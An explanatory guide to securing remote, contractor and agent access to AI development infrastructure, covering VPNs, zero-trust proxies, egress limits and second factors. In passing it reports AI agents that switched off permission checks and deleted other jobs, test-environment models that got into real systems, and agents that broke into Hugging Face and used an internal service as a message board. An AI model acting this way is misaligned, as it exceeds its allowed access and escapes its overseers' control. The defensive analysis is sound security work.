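# Remote and contractor access to AI development infrastructure: VPNs, second factors and separation of duties

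## What is being protected, and who connects from outside

AI development infrastructure consists of the computers, storage, code, credentials and test environments that a developer uses to train, evaluate and host AI models, both before and after release. The processors are in data centres, often owned by a cloud company, and most of the people who work on them connect over a network from an office, a home or a hotel room. Outside firms also connect to rate a model's answers, test models before release or maintain the hardware. Securing this remote access means ensuring that each person or program can reach what the work requires and nothing else.

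An intruder who takes over one of these connections starts with its owner's access, so the possible damage depends on what the connection reaches.

### The assets

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, singles them out because they condense the expensive parts of training (computing power, data and improvements to the algorithms) into something a thief can copy. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense. He still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure of the network before training), but he may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. He can then run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring, and the developer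 cannot recall the copy. It helps the defender that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, which makes copying easier to notice, and that most people who use a model never need to read the file.

Training code is harder to contain than model weights. RAND points out that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture and leave with it, and that many more people need to know it. An intruder who reads the code learns how the developer builds its models. One who can also change the code may be able to tamper with the next model or the machines that train it.

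Research methods are the know-how behind the code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen method gives the thief nothing to run straight away, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided they have the chips, data and engineers to use it. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. An adversary who had obtained that technique before publication could have made each of its own models more useful.

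Credentials include passwords, login tokens and API keys, which are strings that programs use to identify themselves to a service. A credential's value depends on what it gives access to. One API key let a few contractors at labelling vendors use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

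An intruder who only sends prompts to an unreleased model, without copying it, still gains abilities that the public cannot buy, possibly without the safeguards that a public version would carry. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff use heavily for coding and other internal work, and that the company does not plan to release. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's risk report, Anthropic held back its model Mythos 5 until it had safeguards ready for Fable 5, which has identical weights but more filters that block dangerous requests.

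The last assets to protect are test environments, where evaluators often switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards in a third party's test environment, got into real computer systems. A misconfiguration had given them access to the internet. No outside intruder was involved, but anyone who had broken into that environment would have found a model with internet access and no cyber safeguards.

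### The people and programs that connect

Employees usually hold the widest permissions and connect from the most places. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention homes, coworking spaces and conference venues, where a stranger can read a screen or steal a device. Employees can also be a threat. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, report that researchers drew this lesson from an alleged attempt to make recordings at OpenAI and called for tighter controls on what employees can access.

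Contracted engineers may do the same work on the same systems as the AI developer's own staff, but another company employs them. The developer knows less about how they were chosen and may learn late that one of them has left.

Labelling and testing firms supply far more people, who need much less access. Their workers write prompts and score answers, so they need a web page and a working model, but no login to systems near the weights. The commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* puts Anthropic's human-feedback workforce at roughly 50,000 people, and only the vendors had vetted them.

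Outside evaluators are few, but they may need unusual access, such as use of an unreleased model with its safeguards off or a close look at the developer's own defences. A staff member of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI traffic, and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run pre-release models without cyber safeguards.

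Hosting partners' staff maintain the machines that run the models. Some have physical access to the hardware, and some administer software that runs beneath the developer's own, so the developer's login rules may not apply to them. Anthropic says its security work is getting harder partly because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity.

AI agents connect too, often on an employee's login, and a system that checks only the login cannot tell such an agent from the employee. According to the same commentary, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster (a group of linked computers) that held very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic learned of the problem from the deletion, because its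 monitoring did not cover the agents. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

### One connection, from laptop to weights

A hypothetical AI developer has 300 technical staff, 40 contractors from a single vendor and 6 outside evaluators. The weights of its best model fill a 1-terabyte file. One contractor, an engineer working from home, has to find out why the model responds slowly and wants to run a job that loads the weights. A sensible design checks the connection at seven points.

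1. At the laptop, the developer's systems check that the machine is one they have registered and that its software is up to date.
2. At the login page, the engineer gives a password and a second factor, a further proof of identity of a different kind, such as a physical security key. This is authentication: checking who or what is connecting.
3. At the edge of the private network, a VPN (an encrypted connection that puts a distant device on, or partly on, that network) lets the laptop in. The gateway checks which parts of the network a contractor may reach. This is authorization: deciding what an authenticated person or program may do.
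4. At the cluster, the scheduler that accepts jobs checks whether this account may run work on these computers.
5. When the job starts, it runs under an identity of its own. From here on the storage system authenticates a program, and the engineer is present only through it.
6. At the weights, the storage system checks whether that identity may read the file, and a separate service decides whether to release the key that decrypts it.
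7. On the way out, an egress control limits where the job may send data, or how fast.

On matters related to the sixth point, RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, recommends role-based access, encryption in storage and in transit, and keeping weights on secure servers instead of local devices.

A thief who has only the password should fail at the second point, but a genuine contractor with too many permissions passes all seven, as does anyone who has taken over that contractor's session. The remedy is least privilege, which means giving each account only the permissions its work needs. Better authentication does not help in these cases. This engineer needs timings, so a small service could load the weights, run the test and return the timings without letting the engineer read the file.

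Standing access is a permission that a person holds all the time, even when they aren't using it. Suppose the engineer needs the file for two afternoons a month. That is about 8 hours out of 720, but with standing access an intruder can also use the permission during the other 712. With access on request, the engineer asks for the permission and usually gets it for a limited period. This gives an intruder less time to use it, and the protection now depends on the person or system that answers the request. Access on request also affects separation of duties, the practice of dividing a sensitive task so that no one person holds all the permissions it needs.

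Anthropic's list of ten controls on its weights, which the commentary reproduces, covers much the same path, starting with device authorization and hardware security keys. On the network, Anthropic rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations, separates network segments and requires privileged cloud identities to authenticate again every hour. Closer to the weights, two people must approve access, only approved programs may run, and rules restrict the location of cloud storage. Anthropic also limits outbound bandwidth and centrally monitors the whole system. It withheld its caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six, so an outsider cannot judge from the list how well any single control works.

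### RAND's security levels

The protection needed depends on the attacker. RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, sorted attackers into five classes by resources and defined a matching security level for each. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. The last column below lists measures related to access.

| Level | Attack it should usually withstand | Rough scale of the attack | Access measures it adds |
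|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, least privilege |
| 2 | Professional but opportunistic attackers | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Hardware security keys for sensitive actions, weights on servers only, strict remote-work policies |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Approval by more than one party, interfaces that make weights hard to copy, an insider-threat programme |
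| 4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Limits on output rate built into hardware |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

RAND offers the measures as a guide for security teams, not as a compliance standard. In 2024 it judged that level 5 was not yet achievable.

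For remote access, the most important distinction is between levels 2 and 3. Attackers at the first two levels start with no access to the organisation, and RAND explicitly leaves insiders out of level 2, although they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. RAND's examples of insiders are employees, but a contractor with a working account starts from a similar position. If any of the invented developer's 46 outsiders can get near the weights, level 2 is too low a target.

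RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to around the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. At the invented developer, the stricter view would shut out roughly nine in ten of the 346 people with technical access. RAND would ease the conflict with the kind of narrow service that returned the engineer's timings, which lets many people use the weights while few can read them.

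The 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extends the scheme to research methods, with five "insight security levels" against the same five classes of attacker. Much of the defence of weights consists of gathering them into a few guarded places, which is harder to do with methods because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Uploading the invented developer's weights over a home connection at 100 megabits a second would take about 22 hours, whereas a short conversation may be enough to pass on a valuable method. The report therefore bases its defence on compartments, so that few people or devices hold a complete set of methods. It also finds that some routes are open even to amateurs, including exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and former employees.

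Insight level 4 allows remote work only from approved, fixed locations, and level 5 rules it out for work on protected methods. A developer can aim for different levels for the two kinds of asset. The report gives the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for methods.

Leading developers are still some way from the upper levels. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarises a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 for weights. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places both below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, which is a fair reason to doubt the exact placing. But Anthropic's own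 August risk report says that its current protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers using previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer meets that standard.

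## Building the remote connection

The contractor who wants to time the model reaches the developer's private network through a VPN. Most alternatives to VPNs exist to fix something VPNs do badly, so it helps to know first what happens between clicking "connect" and reaching the cluster.

### How a VPN works

The gateway on the developer's side is a server or firewall with a public internet address. The contractor's laptop runs a client program that stores this address. Connecting takes five steps.

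1. The two machines agree on a secret key over a line that anyone may be tapping. In the usual method, Diffie-Hellman key exchange, both sides know a prime number p and a base g. The laptop picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when g^a is divided by p. The gateway picks a secret b and sends the remainder for g^b. Each side then raises the number it received to its own secret power, and both arrive at the remainder for g^(ab). With p = 23 and g = 5, secrets of 4 and 3 give public values of 4 and 10, and both sides end up with 18. Real exchanges use numbers hundreds of digits long, or elliptic curves, so that an eavesdropper who sees both public values cannot in practice work back to the secrets. The gateway also signs its part of the exchange with a key that a certificate ties to its name. Without that signature, an impostor in the middle could run one exchange with each side and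 read everything.
2. Inside the new encrypted channel, the contractor logs in with a password and a second factor. The client may also present a certificate stored on the laptop, which identifies the machine. The gateway checks all this, often through a central login service, and opens a session, a record that traffic under these keys belongs to this account until the session expires.
3. The gateway assigns the laptop an address on the private network, say 10.20.0.15. If contractors' addresses come from a range of their own, firewalls deeper in the network can treat them differently from employees' addresses.
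4. The client sets the laptop's routes, the rules that decide which traffic enters the tunnel and which goes straight to the internet.
5. From then on, the laptop encrypts each packet of data, adds a tag that reveals tampering, and puts the result inside an ordinary packet addressed to the gateway. The gateway checks the tag, decrypts the packet and forwards it. Replies come back the same way.

The VPN encrypts traffic only between the laptop and the gateway. Beyond the gateway, packets are readable unless the application encrypts them, so anyone who controls the gateway may be able to read or change them.

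A successful connection proves that somebody supplied the required login credentials and that the traffic since then comes from a holder of the session's keys. If the gateway checked a machine certificate, the connection also came from something holding that certificate's private key, which ought to exist only on a registered laptop. None of this proves that the person at the keyboard is the contractor, that the laptop is free of malware, that the contract is still running or that the account should have access to model weights. SP 800-46, the guide to remote access from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tells organisations to plan for attackers obtaining laptops, for malware on those laptops and for untrustworthy networks in between. A VPN addresses only the untrustworthy networks.

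### What goes through the tunnel, and where it leads

The routes set in step 4 determine how much of the laptop's traffic the developer sees. With full tunnelling, all of it passes through the gateway, including the contractor's web browsing, so the developer can block known malicious sites and log connections. The gateway needs enough capacity to carry this traffic. If all 346 people with technical access at the invented developer joined video calls at 3 megabits a second each, the calls alone would put about 1 gigabit a second through the gateway.

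Split tunnelling sends only the traffic meant for the private network through the tunnel. It is faster, and it keeps a contractor's personal browsing out of the developer's logs. But it also leaves the laptop connected directly to the open internet while it is connected to the private network, so malware on the laptop can receive an attacker's commands over the internet and carry them out on the private network.

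Full tunnelling does not remove that danger by itself. Malware can send its traffic out through the gateway like any other program unless the developer restricts which outside sites tunnel users can reach. Without that restriction, a full tunnel gives the developer little more than a log of the traffic. Full tunnelling with a short list of permitted sites makes most sense for accounts that can reach the cluster. Split tunnelling is reasonable for someone who needs only the calendar and the staff directory.

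How far an intruder gets after login depends more on the layout of the network than on the tunnel. In a flat network, any machine can open a connection to any other. If the invented developer runs 2,000 servers on a flat network, whoever steals the contractor's session can try all of them, including the forgotten test machine that still has its factory password. In a segmented network, firewalls divide the servers into groups and allow only listed connections between them. The contractor's address range might then reach only two machines, the one that accepts jobs and the one that runs the timing test. The other 1,998 may be as poorly maintained as before, but the intruder has to take over one of the two reachable machines before trying the rest.

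Network segments should match the assets they protect. An AI developer could reasonably separate office tools, source code, the cluster, weight storage and test environments. The interfaces for administering the network and the cluster need their own segment, because whoever controls them can rewrite the rules for every other segment.

The drawback of segmenting a network is upkeep. Researchers constantly start new projects that each need a few new connections, and people ask for new rules far more often than they ask to have old ones removed. After a few years, a segmented network can be nearly flat again. An expiry date on every rule helps, because someone then has to justify keeping it.

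### Alternatives to a VPN

SP 800-46 sorts remote access into four methods: tunnelling, application portals, remote desktops and direct access to single applications. In practice, an AI developer can use a VPN, a proxy that admits users to one application at a time, a guarded relay host or a remote desktop, and will probably need more than one.

A VPN carries almost any kind of traffic, so an engineer's tools work as they would in the office and nobody has to adapt old software. But it connects the laptop to a network when the user usually wants only an application. The developer then has to use firewall rules to block access to everything else the laptop can reach through the tunnel.

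An application proxy gives users access to individual applications instead of a privileged network. The best-known origin of this approach is Google's BeyondCorp, which Rory Ward and Betsy Beyer described in *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security* (2014). Many companies trusted their internal network and concentrated on guarding its edge. Google stopped trusting its internal network, so an employee in a Google building goes through the same checks as one in a café. An internet-facing proxy stands in front of the internal applications. For each request, the system checks the user's login and the device's certificate, looks the device up in an inventory, and decides whether this user on this device may use the application. The laptop never receives an address on a privileged network, so malware on it has no internal servers to scan. As more applications moved behind the proxy, Google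 restricted its VPN to people with a proven need and withdrew it from those who had stopped using it.

NIST turned the idea into a general design in SP 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020). "Zero trust" means that being on a particular network does not by itself give a user access. A policy engine decides whether to grant each request, using the user's identity, the state of the device and the rules for the resource. A policy administrator then opens or closes the path to the resource, and an enforcement point on that path lets traffic through only while it is open. Each grant covers one session with one resource. The contractor's request to the timing service succeeds, but a request from the same laptop to the code store a minute later fails because no rule allows it.

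The proxy works least well with software that does not run in a browser. Engineers work on clusters largely through SSH, a protocol for typing commands on a distant machine, and Google had to wrap SSH connections inside web traffic to get them through its proxy. The access rules also need to be narrow, because a policy that lets "all engineers" open "all research tools" recreates the flat network. SP 800-207 warns that the policy engine and policy administrator become targets.

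A relay host, also called a bastion or jump host, suits command-line work. The contractor opens an SSH session to the relay and from there a second session to the cluster, whose firewalls refuse connections from anywhere else. This gives the developer a single machine to patch and monitor, where it can also record what people type. However, an intruder who takes over the relay could intercept everyone's sessions. SSH can also forward arbitrary traffic, so a relay that permits forwarding is in effect an unplanned VPN. The developer should switch off forwarding and file copying for everyone whose work does not need them, and can put the relay behind a VPN or proxy so that it is not exposed to the internet.

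With a remote desktop, programs run on a machine inside the developer's network. The user's laptop receives a picture of the screen and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. Files stay inside the network provided the developer has disabled the shared clipboard, local drive mapping and remote printing, since a user can copy files out through any of these. A user can still photograph the screen. At 5,000 characters a photograph, a training script of 20,000 characters would take four photographs. This hardly matters for model weights, because a terabyte at one byte a character would take 200 million.

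| Connection | What the user's laptop can reach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN | Every address the routes and firewalls allow | Works with almost any software | Gives network access to people who need one application |
| Application proxy | One application at a time | A stolen session reaches little else | Awkward for software outside the browser; depends on well-kept rules |
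| Relay host | One machine, and the cluster only through it | Commands pass one recorded point | Whoever takes over the relay can get at every session |
| Remote desktop | A picture of a machine inside | Files stay off the laptop | Clipboard and drive sharing undo it; screens can be photographed |

At the invented developer, the six evaluators only need to use a model, so a proxy to that model is enough. The contractor who needs timings can have a proxy to the timing service, and a relay host if the work extends to running jobs on the cluster. Anyone who must read research code on a laptop that the developer doesn't manage should get a remote desktop. The 300 staff can use the proxy for web tools and the relay for the cluster. The VPN is then needed only for the few tools that work with neither, and an odd connection is easier to notice when fewer people have VPN access.

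### The gateway as a target

A VPN gateway is connected to the private network, but it has to run complicated code on messages from anyone on the internet before it has established who sent them. SP 800-46 warns that an attacker who takes over a remote access server can eavesdrop on the traffic, alter it, and use the server to attack other machines. Three flaws that attackers exploited in the summer of 2026 had quite different effects.

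In June, the security company Check Point warned customers of a logic error in how its VPN products validated certificates. The error let an attacker open a VPN session without a valid password, so stronger passwords would not have helped. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Check Point VPN* (2026) rates the severity of the flaw, CVE-2026-50751, at 9.3 out of 10. Only gateways configured for IKEv1, an outdated key-exchange protocol, were exposed. Rapid7's *Critical Check Point VPN Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild (CVE-2026-50751)* (2026) adds that these gateways also accepted old client programs and did not require a machine certificate. A developer that had retired IKEv1 or required machine certificates was therefore not exposed, even before anyone had found the flaw.

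Check Point knew of a few dozen targeted organisations and pointed out that an intruder had to take further steps to reach internal resources. How hard those steps are depends on how the network behind the gateway is segmented.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability affecting Cisco ASA and Secure Firewall Threat Defense Software* (2026) describes a flaw that lets an outsider cut off service by sending a specially made web request that forces the firewall to restart. The alert doesn't mention theft, but if that firewall is the only way in, an attacker can lock out all remote staff, including the people who would respond to an attack. The flaw also affects firewalls that run Cisco's zero-trust access feature. Moving from a VPN to an application proxy reduces what a stolen session can reach, but it still leaves a device on the internet running code that outsiders can probe.

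The worst outcome is an attacker taking control of the gateway. MS-ISAC's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in SonicWall SMA1000 Series Appliances* (2026), an American advisory from September, describes flaws that an attacker can chain together to run code on a remote-access gateway and potentially control it completely. SonicWall had investigated a case that suggested attackers had exploited the flaws.

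Such cases are a small but growing share of all breaches. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, mostly from 2025. Network devices were involved in 5% of the breaches where investigators knew the kind of equipment, up from 1.5% a year before. (The 2025 edition gave 0.3%, but Verizon has since moved remote-access cases into this category and recalculated.) The category also includes routers and ordinary firewalls, so the share for VPN gateways alone must be lower.

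In the same report, VPNs served as a route for attackers in about 16% of "system intrusion" breaches, Verizon's name for the more complex attacks that combine hacking with malware. That share barely changed from the year before, and it includes intruders who logged in with stolen credentials as well as those who exploited a flaw. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* reports from the 2025 edition that VPNs and other edge devices made up 22% of the targets when attackers exploited vulnerabilities, up from 3%. Neither of the earlier figures is comparable with this one, because it is a share of exploitation rather than of breaches.

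Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, and that the median time to a full fix was 43 days. Even in the best years, it found, 60% to 70% of such flaws were still unfixed a week after detection, whatever the organisation's maturity. A security team that can make only about a third of its urgent fixes in the first week should include the remote-access gateway among them.

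When attackers are exploiting a flaw in the gateway, the developer first patches it, or takes the gateway offline until a patch exists. The developer then ends every open session, because a session that an intruder opened before the patch may still work after it. Replacing credentials comes last, because if the developer changed passwords before patching, an intruder on the gateway could collect the new ones as people logged in.

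The developer may have to save snapshots and logs before patching, because an update or restart can wipe the traces that show whether anyone got in. Without those traces, the developer cannot tell how many credentials to replace. *Exploitation of SD-WAN Appliances*, a joint advisory from agencies including the Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber security centres, covers related Cisco equipment that links an organisation's sites. It recommends saving snapshots and logs, patching fully, hunting for signs of compromise and then hardening the configuration. Saving the snapshots and logs takes minutes if someone has rehearsed it, so it is not a good reason to delay the patch.

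The response also depends on the flaw. If it is like SonicWall's, the developer should assume that the intruder has everything the gateway held, including its private keys, service account passwords and the logins that passed through it. A patch and a search of the logs for unexplained restarts are probably enough for a flaw like Cisco's.

### Limiting what leaves

Egress controls are for the case in which someone has got in anyway, or in which a program already inside does something it shouldn't.

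The usual way to limit destinations is an allowlist, where the firewall blocks every outgoing connection except those to listed addresses. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes this arrangement as of June 2024. Staff reached the research environments through what the company called "modern VPN technology", and jobs running there could contact only specific, predefined internet addresses. To keep the list short, OpenAI used private links wherever it could, including for the storage that held the model weights. These links connect two systems through the cloud provider's own network instead of the public internet. OpenAI did not publish the details of its detection measures.

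A single permissive entry can defeat an allowlist. If the list includes a public code-hosting site, a thief with an account there can upload stolen data to it. Allowed systems inside the network can also provide a way out, as OpenAI found in July 2026, when AI agents in one of its cyber-capability tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents' workloads had no direct internet access. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that this restriction is not enough when workloads can reach and exploit shared services, cloud infrastructure or private links that lead outside indirectly. Agents had already used one internal service, Artifactory, as an improvised message board.

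In 2026, the list of paths to close off included private links, which had been part of the defence in 2024. A private link avoids the internet, but the system at its far end may have its own internet connection. Someone reviewing an allowlist therefore has to check what each listed system can reach.

OpenAI has since narrowed or removed outbound access across its research clusters. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another system, except for a service that supplies cached copies of internet content for specific tasks. Two separate layers enforce this, one around each workload's isolated environment and one around the cluster. Further controls are meant to stop a workload from changing its own network boundaries. The company also monitors the volume of data on approved connections. It aims to leave few paths out, if any, even for someone who has taken over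 an entire cluster.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that right after the incident the company paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then cleared workloads one at a time. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads involving Astra, a model then in development, were still waiting to move to the new environments. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises outside testing partners a set of recommended controls for running high-risk evaluations. Both documents are the company's own accounts, written while some of the work was unfinished.

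In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), Anthropic announced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the environments that hold its model weights, and described them as more experimental than its other new controls. It expects to make the limits low enough that even an attacker who has compromised much else would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone notices. Anthropic also found a side benefit, because setting a sensible limit requires learning what data normally leaves and why.

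The time needed to steal a file is its size in bits divided by the outgoing transfer rate. The invented developer's weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits a second, copying them out takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, which is less time than most security teams need to read and confirm an alert. At 10 megabits a second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or a little over 9 days.

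| Outgoing rate | 1-terabyte weights | Same weights at a quarter of the size | 10-megabyte code archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | Under 0.01 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 33 minutes | 0.08 seconds |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours | 0.8 seconds |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days | 8 seconds |

The nine-day estimate assumes that the thief copies the whole file at full size, through one connection, over the network, and that the limit applies to everything that leaves. The theft takes less time if any of these assumptions is wrong. A thief can shrink the file before copying it by storing each weight in fewer bits, as developers routinely do to make models cheaper to run. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the file to a quarter of its size and the time to 2.3 days, usually with some loss of model quality.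 If the limit applies to each connection separately and the thief can open five, copying the smaller file takes about 11 hours. The limit therefore has to apply to the total leaving the environment, and the developer has to know every way out. The thief may also first copy the weights to a part of the network with a looser limit, which is another reason to segment the network. The limit does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

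The nine days help only if someone is monitoring outgoing traffic. If the environment normally sends out 200 megabits a second, an extra 10 is a 5% rise, which is easily lost in ordinary variation. A thief willing to wait 23 days could send the compressed file at only 1 megabit a second. Monitoring therefore has to total the volume sent to each destination over weeks, as well as detect sudden peaks.

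Legitimate transfers are perhaps the most awkward problem. When the invented developer sends its model to a hosting partner, it has to move the same terabyte, and nobody will wait nine days for it. Somebody will create an exception, which will also be the fastest way out for a thief. The exception should name one destination, expire when the transfer ends and need a second person's approval. In 2025, Anthropic said it still had to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls. Its protections still do not cover sophisticated insiders, a group that by its 2025 definition includes anyone who can request access to systems that process the weights. It wrote that weights may eventually have to move to networks with no outside connection.

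Rate limits protect weights because weights are big. The code archive in the table takes only 8 seconds to transfer out at the slowest rate, and a stolen password takes far less. To protect these, the developer has to rely on the allowlist and on keeping intruders from reaching them.

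## Choosing and enforcing the second factor

Keeping intruders away from code and passwords starts at the login page, where the contractor who wants to measure the model's speed types a password and then supplies a second factor. Passwords leak so often that it is safest to assume an attacker already has this one, and to judge the second factor by how hard it is to get past.

### How each factor works

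With a text-message code, the login server texts a random number to the phone number on file and waits for the user to type it in. This proves that somebody can read messages sent to that phone number, but the phone company controls which SIM card receives them. In a SIM swap, a criminal gets the company to move the number to another SIM card, and the codes then arrive on the criminal's phone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), a US government panel's investigation, describes a loose group of extortionists, some of them teenagers, who attacked dozens of large organisations in 2021 and 2022 and offered phone-company insiders as much as $20,000 a week to carry out SIM swaps.

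An authenticator app does without the phone company. At set-up, the server and the app store the same secret key, K. From then on, both calculate the code separately, using a method that M'Raihi and colleagues (2011), in *RFC 6238*, set out as an internet standard:

code = Truncate(HMAC(K, ⌊t / 30⌋)) mod 1,000,000

Here t is the number of seconds since the start of 1970, so ⌊t / 30⌋ counts 30-second intervals. At noon UTC on 5 December 2026 the count was 59,882,400. HMAC is a keyed hash, which mixes the key and the count into a string of bytes that nobody can predict without the key. "Truncate" converts four of those bytes to a number, whose last six digits are the code. A SIM swap doesn't give an attacker the codes, because no message travels to the phone. However, the server has to keep a copy of every user's secret key, and anyone who steals those copies can produce everyone's codes.

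With a push approval, the server sends a login request to an app on the user's registered phone, and the user taps yes or no. This is quick, but a tired person can approve a login that somebody else started. Attackers who have the password may log in repeatedly, often at night, until the user gives in. Number matching removes most of that danger by requiring the user to type a number from the login page into the app. Someone who didn't start the login can't see the number, so they can't approve it by accident.

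A security key is a small device that plugs into a laptop or communicates with it wirelessly. A passkey works the same way, but its secret is usually stored on the user's phone or computer, and a cloud account often copies it between the user's devices. Both follow *Web Authentication*, a specification from W3C, which sets standards for the web.

1. At registration, the key creates a pair of linked numbers for that one site. It keeps the private key and gives the site the public key, which can check a signature but not make one.
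2. At login, the site sends a challenge, a long random number that it has not used before.
3. The browser passes on the challenge together with the address of the page that the user is actually on.
4. The user touches the key. It finds the private key for that site's domain and signs the challenge and the address.
5. The site uses the public key to check the signature. It also checks that the challenge is the one it has just issued and that the address is its own.

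An attacker gains nothing by recording an answer, because the next challenge will be different, or by stealing the site's list of public keys, because public keys cannot sign anything.

### Why a false site can relay a code but not a key's answer

Suppose the contractor follows a link in an email to a copy of the developer's login page, at a slightly different address. The contractor types in the password and the six digits from the app. Whoever runs the false page enters both on the real page before the code expires and is logged in. The real page accepts the code because the formula that generates it doesn't depend on which site the contractor is viewing. Number matching fails in the same way, since the false page can display the number from the real page.

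A security key protects the contractor even if they don't notice that the page is false. The false page can still fetch a genuine challenge from the real site and pass it on, but the contractor's browser reports the false page's address. The key has no credential for that domain, so it normally doesn't respond. If it did, the signature would cover the wrong address and the real site would reject it. Yubico, which makes security keys, attributes the protection to this tie between the private key and the domain.

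The latest version of the WebAuthn standard slightly loosens the tie between a passkey and its domain, as PPC Land reports in *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. Sharing a passkey is convenient for a company with several web addresses, but a page on any of the listed domains can then request a response from the passkey. An AI developer should list only domains that it protects as carefully as its login page.

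The Cyber Safety Review Board ranks phishing-resistant methods such as security keys first, followed by app codes and number matching, then plain push approvals, and finally text messages and voice calls. It says any second factor is better than none. For organisations that can't adopt security keys immediately, it repeats the US cyber-security agency's advice to use app codes or number matching in the meantime.

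### What the studies measured

Measurements support most of this ranking, although they provide little evidence about keys. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined how well Google's login challenges stopped real hijackers between February and May 2018. A challenge uses the same methods as a second factor, but Google presents it only when a login looks suspicious. The sample contained 300,000 challenges to bots, 50,867 to phishers who had stolen a valid password, and 453 to attackers who had targeted particular people. The table gives the share of challenges that attackers failed, with error margins shown where they exceed 2 percentage points.

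| Challenge | Bots | Phishers | Targeted attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | 100% | 96% | 76% (±6) |
| Authenticator app code | 100% (±3) | 94% (±7) | Too few cases |
| Push approval | 100% | 99% | 90% (±9) |
| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | Both of 2 cases |
| Naming the last login location | 100% (±28) | 10% | Too few cases |

Push approvals protect accounts better than text-message codes, and the difference is too large to be chance. The researchers attribute this to Google's prompt, which shows the type and location of the device trying to log in, so a user can see that something is wrong. A text message shows only a code, which may also stay valid for hours or days.

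Part of the gap also arises because an attacker who skipped a challenge to look for an easier one counted as a failure, and targeted attackers skipped 43% of push approvals but only 12% of text codes. Excluding skipped challenges, they passed about 18% of push approvals and 27% of text codes, instead of 10% and 24%. Google did not let someone who failed a strong challenge fall back on a weaker kind. A developer whose login page offers "try another way" may therefore get less protection than these figures suggest.

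The figures for security keys are weak evidence. A margin of error of 28 points suggests only about a dozen cases. Google's public summary, *New research* (2019), accurately reports that nobody who used only security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation, but the researchers' sample contained just two targeted attacks on accounts with keys. The researchers also warn that the study covers only attackers Google already knew about, at one moment in time. The accounts were ordinary Google accounts, and a thief may try much harder to reach the weights of a leading model.

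In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Microsoft researchers Meyer, Burt and colleagues studied workplace accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample by hand to see which ones intruders had entered. To estimate the total number of compromised accounts, the researchers divided the number of confirmed cases by the estimated share of all compromises that the reviews had caught. They estimated that intruders had entered 0.0079% of accounts with a second factor and 1.0071% of those without one, a 99.22% reduction in risk.

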